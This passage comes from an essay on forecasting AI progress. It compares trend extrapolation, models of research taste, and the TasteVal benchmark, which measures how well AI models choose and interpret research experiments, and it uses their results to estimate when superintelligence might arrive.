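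The public contest to speed up the training of a small language model fits Hanson's view. According to another reader of the AI Futures Project's post, 58 data points on the contest's record list spanned a speed-up of about 25 times in under two years, which works out at roughly 6% per record. But the contest has a fixed goal that everybody already knows how to reach, so it is weak evidence about problems that nobody knows how to solve.

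Growing compute could also produce a smooth trend. In MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute may explain apparent algorithmic progress, "rather than many incremental innovations". The trend line would then stay straight only while compute budgets kept growing. Forethought treats the fact that past improvements depended on scale as weak evidence against using them to predict future algorithmic progress.

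### Several speeds of research

Steven Byrnes objects to summarising AI research with a single rate of improvement. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, he separates five things that people call algorithmic progress:

- **Better learning algorithms.** Byrnes guesses that these have saved a factor of about ten in training since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the correction to the rule for balancing data and model size.
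- **Methods for handling long texts.** He thinks they matter a lot but does not know how to measure them.
- **Tuning for particular chips.** This takes constant work but has a ceiling, because a program cannot use more than 100% of a chip.
- **Better data.** This includes text that companies pay experts to write, and training small models on the output of large ones.
- **Changes that efficiency does not capture,** such as RLHF and reasoning.

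Byrnes uses nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, to show how these combine. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs $73 to train, about 1/600 of the roughly $43,000 that GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this factor of 600 might be the product of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from data. These are guesses, and Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models. Still, a forecaster who extends the total for another seven years assumes that each part can repeat its contribution, and tuning probably can't.

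One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* replied that RLHF and training on checkable answers do count as efficiency gains, because a small model with this training can match a larger one without it. This comparison works only for tasks the larger model can do. The same reader credits reasoning training with making advanced mathematics possible, which had been far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If no practical amount of extra compute would have let the older models do it, the gain can't be usefully measured as efficiency, and the efficiency trend leaves out what may be the most important advance of the period.

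Forecasters disagree even on the rate of algorithmic progress. Byrnes quotes an estimate from Epoch AI that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, gives a halving time of two months by one method and 2.9 months by another. Its forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Part of the difference is that "catch-up" progress means reaching a level of ability that some model has already reached, which is easier than extending the frontier.

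Averaging several speeds can also mislead. A laboratory that does half its work nine times as fast and the other half no faster is five times as fast on average. But if it does the two halves in sequence, work that used to take two years will take 1.1 years, not the 0.4 years calculated from the average. Discovery outside AI may be speeding up unevenly too. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, considers several explanations. Language models may suit some fields better than others, but companies may also keep results secret, or the data may be too poor to show an acceleration.

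In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives a deeper reason to distrust the trend. He argues that a fairly simple core of intelligence is still undiscovered, that it would be a new paradigm, and that the human brain proves it exists. If so, we couldn't use the progress of language models to predict when someone will find it. A straight line could be accurate for years and still miss the most important event, which might come earlier or later than the line predicts.

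However, this kind of forecast has underestimated the pace of progress at least once. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. Their model already included some acceleration from automated research, so the surprise was the size of the speed-up. The estimate doesn't show whether new ideas or faster engineering caused it.

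### Coding and research taste

The AI Futures Project's model divides research differently, into coding, which determines how quickly a company can run experiments, and research taste, which determines how much it gains from each one. The model forecasts when AI will take over all of a company's coding, then when AI's taste will match that of the best human researcher. In principle, an AI could reach both milestones without anyone deciding whether its ideas were breakthroughs.

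In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments. Once AI does all the coding and the number of chips is fixed, only better taste can increase the effort much. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces, and *m* is the number of times taste doubles each time efficiency doubles. Good ideas get harder to find, so each time efficiency doubles, researchers need 2^*β* times the effort to keep improving it at the same rate.

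By the time taste has doubled once, efficiency has grown by a factor of 2^(1/*m*), and keeping up the pace takes 2^(*β*/*m*) times the effort. Taste has supplied only a factor of 2. The next doubling of taste therefore takes

2^(*β*/*m*) / 2

times as long as the last. With Lifland's median values from December 2025, *β* = 0.315 and *m* = 0.248, this is about 1.2, so progress from taste alone would gradually slow down. If *m* is larger than *β*, each doubling is quicker than the one before. The project calls this a taste-only singularity, and it happened in 38% of Lifland's simulations.

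These equations have no separate term for a missing idea. If AI research reached a point where no familiar kind of experiment helped, *β* would rise sharply, but in the model, ideas get harder to find at a steady rate.

Readers of the post also doubted that taste is one general skill. One described it as a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments and that become less reliable as the field moves into unfamiliar territory. On this view, an AI that had read every textbook would start well but still need fresh results to keep its taste up to date. Another reader asked whether the scale extends as far as the model assumes. In the model, the best researcher in a thousand, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. An AI nine standard deviations above the median, further than any known researcher, would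 get 3.7³ ≈ 50 times as much.

### TasteVal

Until October 2026, forecasters had to guess how fast AI's research taste was improving. That month, Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research published *TasteVal*. *TasteVal* measures part of research taste directly. The tested system, the Researcher, may only describe experiments and interpret their results. A separate AI, the Coder, writes and runs the programs. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and is not told whether it is working for a person or a machine, so differences in programming skill should not affect the comparison.

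Jaffe and Sherburn use eight AI research tasks, which they keep secret so that models cannot train on them. They published one task that they had not used. It requires the Researcher to choose 500 million tokens of training text (a token is a short piece of a word) from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The score is how well a small model trained on that selection predicts good text in all nine. Each attempt can use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours of computing within a total of 120 hours.

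At least two human experts tried each task under the same limits, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, and most of the difference was the experts' pay.

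The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But their final scores relative to the experts, which don't depend on how quickly a model reached them, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The recent acceleration is therefore in how quickly models reach their scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026:

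| | Kokotajlo's settings | With the TasteVal trend |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a taste-only singularity** | 51% | 88% |
| **Median date for superintelligence** | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| **Chance of superintelligence before 2030** | 46% | 69% |

They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes that the recent trend will continue and also holds in large companies, which run many experiments at once on far more chips. It also assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast. Those parts include much of what people mean by a conceptual breakthrough.

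### Good experiments and new concepts

Choosing good experiments on a short task with a clear score is a real research skill, but it may have little to do with originating concepts. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having an AI with web access sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- **Tuned:** the submission follows an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** it combines published components in a way nobody has published.
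- **Modified:** it changes the structure of at least one such component.
- **Invented:** it contains at least one component that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. This is weak evidence that the models cannot originate ideas, because the human experts did not invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. The tasks may not reward invention, or inventions may be too rare to turn up in a few days' work. There were only about two dozen human attempts, so the experts' true rate of invention could still be above 10%.

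The "Invented" class is also a strict version of the line that TasteVal was meant to make unnecessary. By these rules, InstructGPT would probably count as Composed and residual connections as Modified, because they are highway connections without the gates. The transformer might qualify as Invented because of its multi-head attention, though that was not the main reason for its success. A model could therefore produce advances as important as residual connections without producing anything that counts as Invented. Until GPT-5.6 Sol, no more than one in 30 of each model's submissions counted as Modified.

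The compute limit alone does not rule out large ideas, since an H100 could train the 2017 base transformer in a few hours. A more serious limitation is that every task comes with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts who set the baseline had also used the visible score, so the comparison was unfair to the models. Still, the direction of the results supports Cindy Wu's point that finding something to measure is a large part of research.

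The models had weaknesses even on the ordinary tasks. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest humans began by measuring how much results varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned a bad idea partway through.

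Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress on TasteVal has come from "shallow and moderate optimization" and may slow if further gains require novel ideas. They also say the results could understate what AI can do, because they made little effort to get the best performance out of the models and companies may not yet be training for this skill directly. Their caution about novelty matters more for forecasting, since the test cannot show how a system would perform once familiar methods stopped working.

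### What the methods assume about missing ideas

Lindy's law allows for a missing idea but assumes that one is enough and that it resembles past advances of a chosen size. Extrapolating a trend allows for any number of missing ideas, provided researchers keep finding them as fast as they did while the trend was forming. Kokotajlo has considered relaxing this condition by including a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope. The skills approach assumes that researchers can find whatever is missing through better taste of the kind that forecasters can already measure.

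Forecasters can combine the methods to see how much these assumptions matter. Take the 69% chance of superintelligence before 2030 from the TasteVal calculation, and suppose that it holds only if no idea is missing or if researchers find the missing one in time. By Lindy's law, the chance of finding an idea as large as the transformer within three years is 25%. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that such an idea is missing gets

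0.7 × 69% + 0.3 × 25% × 69% ≈ 53%

This is somewhat generous, because there would be little time to use an idea found in 2029. If the forecaster instead counts reasoning models as an advance of that size, the 25% becomes 60% and the result rises by eight percentage points, to 61%. For someone certain that an idea is missing, the same choice raises the result from 17% to 41%.
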